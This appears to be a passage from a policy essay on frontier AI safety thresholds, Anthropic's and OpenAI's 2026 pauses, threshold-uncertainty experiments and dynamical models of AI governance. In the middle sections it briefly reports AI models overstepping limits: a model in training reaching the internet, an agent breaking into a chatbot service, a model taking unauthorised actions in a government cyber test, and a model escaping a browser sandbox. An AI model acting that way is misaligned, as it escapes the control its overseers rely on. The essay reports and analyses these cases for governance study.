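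The research threshold has changed twice more since February. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold.

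Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress reaches twice the pace Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much, provided automation is plausibly a major cause. The threshold isn't crossed if AI research tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define in a way people can apply. The trigger for the most serious risk in the policy depends on an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without much help from AI.

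### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0. They thought that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would also, in their view, have been a believable signal because it was costly. If Anthropic instead published a report calling the risk unacceptably high and then justified releasing the model anyway, the effect on the public and governments would be much smaller. They also worried that other companies would copy the removal of the pause commitment but not the new reports.

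They became more positive on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. No existing safeguard had become weaker. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only when both a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

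Anthropic replies that no established organisations carry out such reviews yet. In April it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review. This answers part of the complaint, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to announce the change early instead of quietly ignoring the policy later. But people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and Mowshowitz thought breaking them made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic now say it "intends" to do things, not that it is "committed" to them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that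 Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic's staff gave different answers. Karnofsky pointed to the escape clause and to the company's standing right to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, argued that the old policy had stated clearly where the lines were, and that the plan always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded the most, writing that the first version and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including Thomas's own. Thomas also thought that crisp thresholds written years in advance were a bad way to make safety policy.

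These replies give reasonable grounds for changing the policy, but much less reason for outsiders to rely on the next one. The escape clause adds little support, because it would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards only when a rival was passing a threshold without protections, and would have required the company to say so and to press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 removed the general obligation before that condition was met.

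Another problem is separate from trust. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that without a yes-or-no threshold, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A risk report every few months can accurately record that rise without ever requiring anyone to stop.

### OpenAI and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has two main levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice.

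No model had reached Critical before the summer of 2026. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. Like Anthropic a year earlier, OpenAI took precautions without waiting for confirmation. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

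Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI called the current framework too narrow and said it would revise it.

By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because such a test may have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model. During that test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser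 and took control of the computer running it.

OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra, but initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, the predecessor tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The large training run had restarted on 28 August.

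The threshold quickly changed what OpenAI did, but it's hard to say how much of the slowdown it caused. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the July break-in and the Astra results, and in its September account it dates the two-week pause from the break-in. It might have introduced some of the controls without any threshold. OpenAI also made its own judgment that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the response was sufficient.

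The September pause in training and testing looks even less like the result of reaching a threshold. It came after a model in training reached the internet, as described earlier. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says only that the company paused "to undertake safety and security work, at a real competitive cost". InfoCom, citing the technology site TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one of them, an agent got into a public chatbot service while doing a training task.

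Anthropic paused too, having dropped its promise to do so. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents disclosed in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. (Anthropic has also delayed new pre-training by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with incidents.)

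This is some evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. It is debatable whether several weeks is long enough, but it is longer than most critics would have predicted in April. The pause also shows that a company can pause without a written commitment to do so. A visible failure seems to have influenced both companies more than a test score did.

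### A common yardstick for the whole industry

Both companies complain that they have to make costly safety decisions without knowing what their rivals will do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits to address this problem. One is a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds below the ceiling.

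To measure capability, they favour perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimate the probability of each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came *i*th, then over a text of *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

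A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score 0. A lower score is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki links scores on one of OpenAI's private test sets to the abilities that appeared at each level. The third column below converts each score into the probability the model typically gave the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

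| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it falls however a developer improves a model, whereas a compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. But Pachocki openly acknowledges that perplexity has weaknesses as a measure.

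Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different test texts and training data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Companies can solve these problems if they cooperate. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft ran one of its models on OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the model scored 0.819. The two companies split text into tokens the same way, so their numbers are directly comparable. For companies that split text differently, Microsoft's AI chief suggests measuring the prediction error per byte of text instead.

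Perplexity's most damaging weakness is that it misses improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable by learning to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected very little of that progress. A developer could also stop pre-training just short of the limit and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore needs the other evaluations it plans to use, but they bring back the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic.

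The lowest achievable score, or floor, is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's test set is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Equal drops in score could therefore reflect very different gains in ability, and the gains get larger close to the floor.

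Finally, the score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, because monitoring gets harder as models improve. For example, Pachocki says a developer might have to show a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. This is a sensible place to start, because if monitoring fails, most later failures become harder to notice.

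The proposal still lacks most of what a trigger needs, though. It has an indicator, but no level and no date for setting one. It doesn't specify how much monitorability is enough, who would judge, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. InfoCom notes that it also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The ceiling relative to human ability is even vaguer, since nobody has measured people's general ability by how well they predict OpenAI's code. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

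OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) was more specific about enforcement than the 2026 proposal, which names no international enforcement body. It proposed that an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, should inspect and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

### Why an uncertain threshold invites retreat

Experiments on climate negotiations suggest that uncertainty about where danger begins may be much of the reason companies retreat from their thresholds. The expense of safety is another possible explanation, but a less specific one.

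In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

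With a known threshold of 150, each student's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If one student buys only the ten cheap chips while the others buy 15 each, that student saves €5 but loses €15 because the group misses the target. So nobody gains by buying less than their share, as long as they expect the others to buy theirs. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the students had paid, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the chip was worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group of ten, but most such chips cost €1. The students therefore faced a prisoners' dilemma, in which they would all be better off if everyone bought more, but each did better by leaving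 it to the others.

Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, so there were four versions of the game with ten groups each.

| What was uncertain | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10–20) | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100–200) | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not harm it. Students who were uncertain about the threshold proposed higher targets than the others and pledged slightly more, but between 75% and 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of students contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

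Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups cooperate when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide, with a sharp change in between. The payoffs above show why. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *W* chips, an expensive chip is worth €15/*W* + €0.05 to its buyer. That exceeds its €1 cost only if *W* is less than about 16, and in the experiment *W* was 100. Better tests of dangerous capabilities might therefore help cooperation little until they become quite precise, and then help a lot.

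Anthropic's history resembles the version of the game with an uncertain threshold. The company pledged a great deal when its thresholds were distant, and offered less as they came closer and proved hard to locate. In that version of the game, students most often bought exactly ten chips, all of them cheap. Similarly, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it could implement on its own, and dropped its unilateral promise of the safeguards it couldn't.

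The comparison has limits. The students were equals who decided once, while AI companies differ greatly in resources and can respond to one another for years. The students also knew that a catastrophe threshold existed, while AI developers disagree about whether one does. A careful student could make up for a careless one by buying more chips, but one developer's dangerous model might cause a disaster however careful the others are. A student who bought fewer chips saved only their price, whereas an AI company that keeps developing may also take its rivals' customers. The last two differences probably make cooperation harder in AI than in the experiment.

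A shared perplexity limit would remove uncertainty about where the line was, but it wouldn't have the same effect as a known threshold in the game. The students stayed above 150 because falling short was sure to cost them €15. In such cases, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, nature itself enforces the agreement. If a company reached 0.69 when the agreed limit was 0.70, no penalty would follow unless people imposed one.

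Some treaties leave countries worse off if they stay out than if they join. Barrett and Dannenberg's examples include the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't take part. An AI agreement might do something similar by denying advanced chips or market access to developers who refuse the limits. In the meantime, even an uncertain threshold can help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later review of threshold experiments, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

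### Which triggers worked

| Trigger | What the company did | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons threshold, May 2025 | Activated ASL-3 as a precaution | Kept, with a narrower security standard |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold, February 2026 | Judged it not crossed, but published a sabotage report | Removed two weeks later |
| Anthropic's later safety levels | Never activated them | Replaced by recommendations to the industry |
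| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, August 2026 | Tightened controls, delayed parts of development, then released the model | Still in use in September, with a revision planned |

In both cases where a threshold produced clear action, the company could build the safeguards by itself within weeks or months and then carry on. Anthropic rewrote its rules when the safeguards might have meant stopping for years. No developer has yet kept to a threshold when doing so could mean stopping that long, so there is little evidence on whether developers would honor a voluntary threshold when the stakes are highest.

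The documents also can't show what would have happened without the thresholds. Anthropic might have built its classifiers anyway to avoid a scandal, and OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security after July whatever its framework required. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's leaders overruled any advice on Astra, or how close Anthropic's staff came to deciding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says its September pause had a real cost, but its November proposal gives no figure for that cost and doesn't list the training runs that were stopped.

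## What does it mean to treat AI development as a dynamical system?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected its rivals to keep developing AI. That reasoning involves feedback, since whether one developer keeps up a burdensome safety practice depends partly on how many others do. A modeller can write that feedback as an equation and calculate how the number of developers following the practice changes over time.

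### One equation, worked through

The modeller starts by choosing the state variables. Here there is only one, *x*, the share of frontier developers that follow a costly practice, such as letting outside auditors test every model before release.

Next we need a rule for how *x* changes. Suppose the practice costs a developer $6 million a year and brings in $10*x* million, which grows with *x* because customers come to expect audits once they are common. A developer that follows the practice is then better off than one that doesn't by 10*x* − 6, or 10(*x* − 0.6), million dollars a year. So the practice pays only when more than 60% of developers follow it.

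A standard way to turn payoffs into motion is *replicator dynamics*, which *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) applies to AI companies. A strategy spreads when it pays more than the average and shrinks when it pays less. For two strategies, this gives

dx/dt = *s x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − *a*)

The left side is the rate at which *x* changes. On the right, *a* is the share at which the practice breaks even (0.6 here) and *s* sets how quickly developers respond. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) slows change when nearly everyone already behaves the same way.

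The modeller then looks for resting points, where the rate of change is zero. There are three: 0, 0.6 and 1.

To test stability, the modeller moves *x* slightly away from each equilibrium. Just above 0, the term *x* − *a* is negative, so *x* falls back. Just below 1, it is positive, so *x* rises again, and both points are therefore attractors. At 0.6, a slightly lower share keeps falling and a slightly higher one keeps rising, so this point is unstable and separates the two attractors. In general, an equilibrium is stable if the slope of the equation's right-hand side is negative there. The slopes here are −0.6*s* at 0, +0.24*s* at 0.6 and −0.4*s* at 1. If *s* is 1 per year, a small disturbance near full adoption shrinks by about a third each year.

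That leaves the basins of attraction. Every share below 0.6 leads to 0, and every share above it leads to 1.

Suppose half of developers follow the practice. Officials could raise *x* directly by persuading or paying a few more to adopt it, or they could subsidise audits. A subsidy of $1.5 million lowers the cost to $4.5 million, which lowers *a* to 0.45.

| Measure, starting from *x* = 0.50 | What happens (with *s* = 1 per year) | Final share |
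|---|---|---|
| None | Falls to 10% in about 8 years | 0 |
| Raise *x* once to 0.55 | Falls to 10% in about 11 years | 0 |
| Raise *x* once to 0.65 | Rises to 90% in about 10 years | 1 |
| Lower *a* to 0.45 for four years | Reaches 58%, then falls back | 0 |
| Lower *a* to 0.45 for five years | Reaches 62%, then keeps rising | 1 |

The subsidy works because 50% is above the new break-even share, so the practice spreads by itself. It passes 60% after about 4.4 years, and officials can then withdraw the subsidy. If they withdraw it after four years, the practice loses all the share it gained.

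### Temporary effects and trajectory shifts

The table can be used to distinguish a trajectory shift from a temporary effect precisely. Let *D*(*t*) be the share of developers following the practice with the measure, minus the share without it. The effect was temporary if *D* shrinks to zero after the measure ends; otherwise, the measure has shifted the trajectory. Raising *x* to 0.65 makes *D* grow from 0.15 towards 1. Raising it to 0.55 makes *D* shrink to zero, because the share falls back to 50% in about 2.8 years and then follows the path it would have taken without the measure, 2.8 years late.

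A temporary effect can still be worthwhile, because audits during those extra years might catch a dangerous model and the delay gives officials more time to arrange a subsidy.

This all assumes that the payoff from the practice rises as more developers adopt it. If the payoff fell instead, perhaps because audits impress customers only while they are rare, the last term would be (*a* − *x*). The middle resting point would then be the only attractor, and the effect of a one-off push in either direction would fade. If the payoff didn't depend on *x*, the practice would either spread to everyone or die out, regardless of the starting value of *x*.

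Some evidence suggests that developers' choices would depend on one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just done so. This fits the equation's general shape, but it doesn't show whether there is a ridge or where it would be.

Moving the ridge may also take more than one measure. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses replicator dynamics with several populations, including AI users and creators. In that model, creators have a robust incentive to build safely only when monitoring is affordable and penalties for unsafe behaviour are meaningful. A regulator that raised fines without making violations easier to detect might barely change *a*.

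### Adding up value over time

The equation predicts where *x* goes but not how much anyone should care. Philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, approaches long-term effects from the other side. Ord's trajectory is a curve of value over time. Its height, *v*(*t*), is how good things are for humanity at time *t*, and the area under it is the total value of the future:

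*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄τ*

The integral runs from now until humanity's end at time *τ*, and *v̄* is the average height. The value of an action is the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it.

Ord describes four idealised changes. An *advancement* makes humanity reach each level earlier by a fixed time, such as a year. A *speed-up* makes everything happen faster from now on. A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, and an *enhancement* raises it by the same percentage.

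The table gives Ord's formula for each, with invented numbers. Value is 1 unit a year now (*v*₀), averages 5 over the future and ends at 8 (*v_τ*). The last two columns show the units of value added if the future lasts 1,000 or 2,000 years.

| Change | Value added | Size in example | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by *δ*, end date fixed | (*v_τ* − *v*₀)*δ* | 1 year | 7 | 7 |
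| Advancement by *δ*, end also moves | −*v*₀*δ* | 1 year | −1 | −1 |
| Speed-up by factor *γ*, end date fixed | (*v_τ* − *v̄*)(1 − 1/*γ*)*τ* | 1% | 30 | 59 |
| Speed-up by factor *γ*, end also moves | −*v̄*(1 − 1/*γ*)*τ* | 1% | −50 | −99 |
| Gain of *g* | *gτ* | 0.01 units a year | 10 | 20 |
| Enhancement by factor *γ* | (*γ* − 1)*v̄τ* | 1% | 50 | 100 |

A one-year advancement skips a year at today's level. If the end date is fixed, perhaps by the sun burning out, humanity gets an extra year at the final level in exchange. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a technology that destroys its inventors, the end comes a year sooner and nothing replaces the skipped year. Ord argues in a follow-up essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, that this second possibility undermines a standard case for faster progress. Still, if the final years are ten times as good as the present,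 advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed.

Unlike the other changes, an advancement also doesn't become more valuable the longer humanity lasts. Reducing extinction risk behaves like an enhancement. Raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards by 1.0125.

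Many gains are smaller than they look because they would have happened later anyway. Making a discovery five years before someone else would have leaves the world better off for only those five years. Similarly, an AI audit law that a legislature would have passed two years later brings its benefits forward by only two years. Ord thinks changes are most likely to be permanent when something is about to become locked in, such as the values that guide a society, or when the alternative is an irreversible loss.

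Ord notes that the effects of early actions can also last if society has several long-term equilibria and the actions change which one it reaches. This happens when *x* crosses the ridge. Suppose a year in which every developer follows the practice is worth 1 unit, and a year in which half do is worth 0.5. The push to 0.55 delays the decline by 2.8 years, which adds about 1.5 units in total. The push to 0.65 eventually adds nearly 1 unit every year for as long as the practice matters. So a slightly larger push can be worth far more, but only if the ridge is where officials think it is and nothing later pushes *x* back.

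Ord's framework works only if we can add up value across time, and it leaves out moral considerations that aren't about value, such as unbreakable rules. It also can't show which actions would produce an enhancement, because that requires a causal model.

### Restraint against acceleration

*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a June 2026 project from the research programme AI Safety Camp, attempts such a model for the politics of AI, with three layers. The bottom layer contains the technology and the market, which drive AI development. This layer produces present harms and fears of future ones, which make up the middle layer. In the top layer, activists, companies and the public turn these concerns into regulation, or obstruct it, and the regulation limits development in the bottom layer.

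In this model, capability growth reinforces itself because each advance improves the tools for making the next and attracts investment. Safety research also benefits from better AI, but it competes with capability research. Industry can also use its growing wealth to lobby against limits. In a smaller version of the model, with just a self-reinforcing capacity and a restraint on it, growth levels off only if the restraint responds to the gap between the two faster than the capacity accelerates.

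Two equations are enough to reproduce the rule. Let *C* be capability and *L* the amount of restraint, and suppose both grow in proportion to the gap between them:

d*C*/d*t* = *r*(*C* − *L*)  and  d*L*/d*t* = *k*(*C* − *L*)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap changes at the rate (*r* − *k*) times its size. If *k* is larger than *r*, the gap closes and capability stops growing. If they are equal, capability rises in a straight line. If *k* is smaller, capability grows exponentially.

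When capability levels off, its total rise equals the initial gap divided by (*k*/*r* − 1). The rise equals the gap if restraint is twice as responsive as capability, and is five times the gap if restraint is only 1.2 times as responsive. At 0.8 times, capability rises without limit. When the ratio is near 1, slightly faster regulation could therefore greatly reduce how far capability rises.

The modellers point out that warnings pass through many steps before they become regulation, with losses and delays at each. Strong public reactions can make up for losses elsewhere in the chain. A transparency law that directly restricts nothing may still be valuable if it helps a government respond faster to the next incident, and this is the project's best argument for modest-looking laws.

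But every quantity in the full model varies smoothly from 0 to 1, so the model uses an average "incident rate" in place of sudden, headline-making disasters. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed a few specific security failures. A model that averages such events can't show how much depends on when each one happens.

### Low trust and unstable trust

A system's level and its stability are easy to confuse. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) separates them in a model of public trust in the AI that governments use for tasks such as allocating health care or welfare.

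In the model, each person's trust depends on the trust of the people around them, their own initial outlook, and how much controversy they perceive. Controversy depends on a baseline rate, trust, and past controversy. The two most important parameters are *γ*, how much of the memory of past controversies survives each step, and *β*, how strongly controversy generates more controversy. When these effects dominate, each step multiplies a disturbance by roughly *γ* + *β*.

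With the main settings, *γ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.4, so a scandal's effect shrinks by about 10% a step and halves in roughly seven steps. If *β* were 0.48, halving would take about 34 steps. If *β* were above about 0.50, the effect would grow until the model stopped making sense.

The trust people begin with affects where trust settles, but not whether it recovers from a shock. Trust in government AI could therefore be high in one country and still collapse after a single change in its media, while in a sceptical country it could return to the same low level after every scandal. Officials could not tell from a survey showing high trust whether the system was robust or fragile. They would need to know how quickly trust returned after the last few scandals.

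Stability in this sense isn't necessarily good. Lai and colleagues point out that trust might recover because people gave up complaining, even though nobody fixed the problem.

Unlike the developers' equation, the model is linear, so its effects are always proportional to their causes. When it is stable, it has only one resting point, so a change in its parameters can have a permanent effect but a one-off shock cannot, however large. In the developers' equation, a single push from 0.50 to 0.65 had a permanent effect. Neither result comes from data, because the modeller decides whether the effect of a one-off measure can last by choosing a linear or a curved equation. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model leaves out tipping and that they have not calibrated its parameters against real trust data.

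### The coexistence model and its percentages

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses a nonlinear model with several attractors. The model tracks how well humans are doing, how developed AI is, how strong and legitimate governance is, and how much conflict there is. In the model, humans and AI benefit each other, but a lopsided relationship creates conflict, which governance can reduce.

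Chakraborty mapped the basins by running the model from 1,225 starting points, a grid of 35 initial levels of AI development by 35 initial levels of governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7.0% to a state in which neither side benefits much. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination.

These percentages are shares of the starting points on a grid. They would be probabilities only if the equations were right and the real starting point were equally likely to lie anywhere on the grid. A modeller could change them by choosing a different grid, without changing the model. If the grid had included another 1,225 points with even higher AI development, and all of those led to domination, the coexistence share would have fallen to about 26%. The shape of the boundary might be informative, but it also depends on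 parameters that Chakraborty chose for illustration.

The most interesting claim drawn from the model is that governance can be excessive. On an index where higher is better, the main case scored 0.991, no governance 0.320, and very strict governance 0.352. But the index rises with AI development, so rules that hold AI back lower the score almost by definition. Someone who cared only about avoiding domination would rate the strict case as highly as the main one, since both scored zero for domination. The conflict results are better evidence for the claim, because conflict was more than three times as high under strict governance as in the main case, though still lower than with no governance.

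The shock tests suggest that recovery speed alone is not enough to measure resilience. Without governance, the model recovered quickly from shocks, but to a bad state. With strict governance, it took 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance, compared with at most 7.4 in the main case.

Chakraborty also proves that, under certain conditions, the system settles at a single coexistence equilibrium wherever it starts. The proof doesn't apply to the simulations, because a system with three different outcomes doesn't meet those conditions.

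### Do exact numbers give vague ideas false authority?

Critics of system-dynamics models have long objected that precise numbers make poorly understood concepts look settled. "Public grievance" and "governance" have no natural units, yet a figure such as 52.5% looks like a measurement, and a smooth graph of grievance against governance can hide how little anyone knows about either.

The AI Safety Camp modellers reply that being specific is different from being confident. They found that assumptions that had seemed harmless in conversation became uncomfortable once they had to be exact enough to calculate with, and their list of known unknowns grew as the work went on. They regard the causal diagram as the main product and use the simulated graphs mostly to check that it is consistent. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* defends simulation on similar grounds, as a way to reveal side effects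 and adaptive responses to a policy before anyone adopts it.

This is a good reason to build models, but a weaker reason to publish their output. The people who build a model feel the discomfort of each guess, while an official who sees only the final graph doesn't. The AI Safety Camp team also revised its model whenever the results seemed implausible. That is reasonable if the aim is to make beliefs explicit, but the results then can't count as evidence for those beliefs.

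The objection applies less to some results than to others. The rule about restraint and acceleration holds for every value of *r* and *k*, as long as the two equations describe the situation, so a critic has to dispute the model's structure. The 52.5% figure depends on the structure, the parameters and the grid. Modellers can show which kind of result they have by varying the parameters over plausible ranges and reporting what changes. Chakraborty did some of this, while the AI Safety Camp team left it for future work. It would be better still to estimate the parameters from data, as EleutherAI tries to do for human oversight.

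### An experiment with AI agents

Researchers can rerun small societies of AI agents to look for attractors, which they can't do with the development of AI itself. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (July 2026), Qian tested how such a group responds to incentives and controls.

Each run had 20 agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which repeatedly chose among 16 positions numbered 0 to 15. An ordinary reward peaked at position 12, where it was worth 12*g*, while a control bonus, *c*, was available only at position 0, which represented the behaviour an overseer wants. Agents also earned 1 for sharing a position with neighbours. A run lasted 18 rounds, and Qian measured the last 12.

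Qian had committed in advance to testing a theory in which misalignment, measured by the group's average distance from position 0, changes smoothly with *g* and *c*. The main test consisted of 72 runs, eight for each of nine combinations of *g* and *c*. The theory requires agents to stay spread out over the positions, but in every run they bunched together too tightly for the test to apply. The official result was therefore inconclusive.

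The agents' behavior instead looked much like the two-valley picture. In the three combinations where *c* was larger than 12*g*, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of all 24 runs. When the ordinary reward was much larger, they gathered at or near position 12. When the two were closer, identical settings could produce opposite results. With *c* at 6 and 12*g* at 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward peak and one ended almost exactly at position 0.

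Another 32 runs tested small changes to the payouts. From that same combination, raising *c* by 0.5 had no measurable effect, while lowering *g* by 0.5 moved the group to position 0 in all eight runs. In a second setting, where the agents were already at position 0, neither change had any effect. Qian concludes that interventions on such groups either switch attractors or do nothing, and that "a bit more oversight" may not produce a bit more alignment. Qian's advance plan did not include this interpretation of the extra runs, and Qian labels it exploratory.

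The comparison between the two changes is unfair because lowering *g* by 0.5 cut the top reward by 6, while raising *c* by 0.5 added only 0.5 to the bonus. Raising the bonus by 6 would have taken it to 12, well above 8.4, and might have worked just as well. The experiment suggests that a change has to be large enough to make the other option more rewarding. It gives no reason to think that cutting bad incentives is generally better than adding controls.

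Much of the result also has a simpler explanation. The agents could see the payout table, and capable agents with that information will tend to choose the position that pays most. They were identical, so they switched together. Real developers have different costs, investors and beliefs, and would probably switch at different points. The industry as a whole could therefore respond gradually even if each developer switched abruptly. Qian notes that giving agents different objectives might keep them spread out, and that the results come from one model family in a toy setting. In an earlier test with a much smaller model, the agents stayed scattered and barely responded to either payout.

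Research on social conventions gives somewhat better reason to expect tipping points among people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment that found tipping points in human groups, and a 2021 study by Andreoni and colleagues showing that measurable features of a population can predict the tipping point. If that held for AI developers, officials could estimate *a* before paying for a push. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which a committed minority of AI agents tipped the rest, but warns that AI agents still behave inconsistently in simulations of society.

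*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports more recent evidence to the contrary. Making as many as 10% of the AI agents in a group stubborn moved the group's final average opinion by at most 0.15. The main effect was to make consensus less common. The rate of consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% in groups built on one small model, and by about 17 and 21 percentage points in groups built on two other models. A model with only one variable and two attractors can't represent this failure to agree. If developers behaved similarly, a government that backed a few committed safety leaders in the hope of tipping the industry might end up with many incompatible practices and no common standard.

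## What does a calibrated model of human oversight predict, and can it be trusted?

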